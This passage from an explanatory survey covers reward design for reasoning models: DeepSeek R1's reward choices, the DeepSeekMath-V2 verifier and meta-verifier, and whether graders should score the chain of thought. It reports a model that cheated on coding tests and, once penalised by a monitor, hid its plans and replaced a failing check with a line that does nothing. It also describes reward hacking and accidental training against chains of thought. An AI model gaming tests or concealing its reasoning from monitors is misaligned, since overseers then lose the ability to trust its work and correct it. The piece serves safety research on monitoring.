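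The paper lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a given step was correct, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels didn't scale. They also wrote that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking. They found such models good at ranking a policy's answers, which fits the best-of-n results of Lightman and colleagues, but thought the advantage too small to justify the computation it added to large-scale training. The paper gives no figures for these attempts, so a reader can't tell how good the reward models were or whether a rule such as taking the lowest step score would have made them work.

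The finished R1 did use learned rewards for general requests, which have no answer to check. DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness data came from comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, adds that DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage. It set this limit to avoid overoptimization, because with more steps the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

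Later reports describe the same split between rule-based and model-based rewards. DeepSeek's report on V3.2, from December 2025, describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each general prompt. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) has the language model compare its own answers using a set of rubrics. Moonshot continually updates this critic during training with new answers to problems that a program can check, and hopes that the improved judgement carries over to tasks that a program cannot check. Some of the rubrics forbid opening compliments and statements about how good the answer is, both easy ways to get a higher score. Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident answers where doubt would be more appropriate.

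### A learned scorer for proofs, and a check on its criticisms

DeepSeek returned to learned rewards for reasoning when it turned to mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer isn't enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write proofs and another, the verifier, to grade them. Experts supplied the first labels by giving each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound apart from small errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fundamental flaw. The verifier writes a list of problems and then a grade. Its reward for the grade is

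1 − |verifier's grade − expert's grade|

A verifier could earn the full reward by correctly grading a flawed proof 0 but citing a flaw that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems the verifier listed were real and justified the grade. The verifier's reward became the product of the grade reward and the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade with an invented criticism earned little or nothing. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of grading accuracy. The meta-verifier produced both quality scores, so they are not an independent measurement.

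The proof writer also has to grade its own work. Its reward is

0.76 · (verifier's grade for the proof) + 0.24 · (quality of the self-assessment)

A writer that produces a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails, and nothing if it claims that the proof is perfect. The writer therefore gets a higher reward for admitting an error than for hiding it, and a still higher one for correcting it.

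As the writer improves, it produces proofs that are hard for the verifier to grade, and these become the next training data. To label them, the system runs many independent analyses of each proof and has the meta-verifier check every analysis that reports a problem. A proof gets the lowest grade that enough confirmed analyses support, or 1 if the meta-verifier confirms none of the reported problems. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

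The second check is essential to that procedure. Suppose, for illustration, that each analysis has a 10% chance of detecting a subtle flaw. At least one of 64 independent analyses will then detect it 99.9% of the time. But if each analysis of a sound proof has a 5% chance of reporting a false flaw, 96% of sound proofs will also receive at least one such report. Now suppose the meta-verifier confirms 95% of real flaws and 5% of false ones, and the system marks a proof down only when at least two reports are confirmed. It will then mark down about 99% of the flawed proofs and 1% of the sound ones. These figures assume independent errors. A flaw that every analysis misses will go undetected, and the writer and the verifier are more likely to miss the same flaws because DeepSeek builds each from the other's checkpoints.

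The paper reports complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs, ran 64 analyses of each, and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The scores therefore reflect heavy selection as well as training, and don't isolate the meta-verifier's contribution. They show that a learned scorer can support strong proof writing when developers keep retraining it and check the reasons it gives. DeepSeek had earlier objected to learned rewards partly because this kind of upkeep takes extra resources.

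### Whether to reward the chain of thought

The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 grades proofs written for a reader. Developers disagree about whether any grader should also score the chain of thought that comes before an answer.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues argued that rewarding each step is inherently safer than rewarding results because it directly reinforces reasoning that people endorse, and that it should also make the reasoning easier to interpret. They said that a reward for results alone is harder to scrutinise, and that in the worst case a model trained on it could learn to exploit it. They added that safety methods often lower performance, which discourages developers from using them, but that step labels raised performance. Their evidence covers mathematics and best-of-n selection, and they say they don't know how far it generalises.

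OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which shares an author with the 2023 paper, recommends against strong optimisation of the chain of thought. It describes training a reasoning model on coding tasks in which the model had to make a project's tests pass. The model learned two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all the training environments. The plan to cheat often appeared in its chain of thought, for instance as a proposal to skip every test. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a monitor, detected far more of the cheating when given this reasoning than when given only the actions. Staff then repaired the faulty environments, and the cheating rate dropped.

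The researchers next used the monitor as part of the reward, with a penalty whenever it flagged the chain of thought. The penalised model cheated less than an unpenalised one and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the model no longer mentioned it in its chain of thought. In one case the model discussed a plausible repair there, then replaced the failing check with a line that does nothing. The monitor saw only the chain of thought in this experiment, so one that also read the edits might have caught this case.

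A monitor used in this way is a reward model, so training selects for its errors as it would for any other reward model's. Suppose that a model cheats in 20% of its attempts and says so in 19 of every 20 cases. A monitor that catches only the open cheating detects 95% of the total. If training makes open cheating 100 times less likely relative to everything else, total cheating falls to about 1.5% of attempts, but the monitor now detects only 16% of it, even though concealed cheating has hardly become more common. If concealed cheating also earns more than honest failure, further training will increase it, and the monitor will detect little of the increase.

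OpenAI concedes that light pressure on the chain of thought can make models more capable and better behaved, but objects that developers would struggle to tell when a model starts concealing its reasoning. It therefore recommends leaving the chain of thought unrestricted and, if users will see it, having a separate model summarise or clean it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks developers should complete before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach models to evade monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should also remove exploitable tasks from their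 training data and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, so the document describes intended practice and doesn't prove that every run complies.

Under this rule, a grader that can't read the chain of thought has to detect cheating from actions and outputs, where the 2025 monitor did much worse, so it will reward some cheating that a better-informed grader would have penalised. But the rule also keeps training from directly optimising the chain of thought, so the developer can still use it as evidence about the reward. In the repaired coding environments, reading the reasoning exposed faults in the scorer, which staff could then fix for every later attempt.

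Other developers have set different limits on rewarding the chain of thought, or failed to keep to their own. DeepSeek based R1's helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but based its safety reward on the chain of thought as well. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. That reward targets the form of the reasoning and gives the model no direct incentive to leave out a plan to cheat, so the 2025 experiment is weaker evidence against it.

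Anthropic accidentally exposed chains of thought to the reward function. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cites Anthropic's report that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the first discovery. These errors show that a developer can break the rule against such exposure for a long time without noticing. Exposure alone doesn't show that training altered the reasoning, since that would happen only if the reward varied with what the reasoning said.

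Part of the disagreement arises because the chain of thought served different purposes in the two sets of experiments. In the 2023 experiments it was the solution, written in short steps that a labeller could mark right or wrong. In the coding experiment it was closer to working notes, and the penalty applied to stated intentions. A developer can follow both pieces of advice to some extent by asking the model for a separate written solution, grading each step of it, and leaving the notes ungraded. This protects monitoring, but it doesn't secure every benefit hoped for in 2023, because the graded solution may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

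Keeping graders away from a model's written reasoning may not be enough to keep that reasoning informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that researchers worry more broadly that changes in training procedure, data and scale could all make reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect measures: how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning, and how far it can control what it writes in that reasoning. Better base models and some architecture changes improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over it. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports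 that the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.
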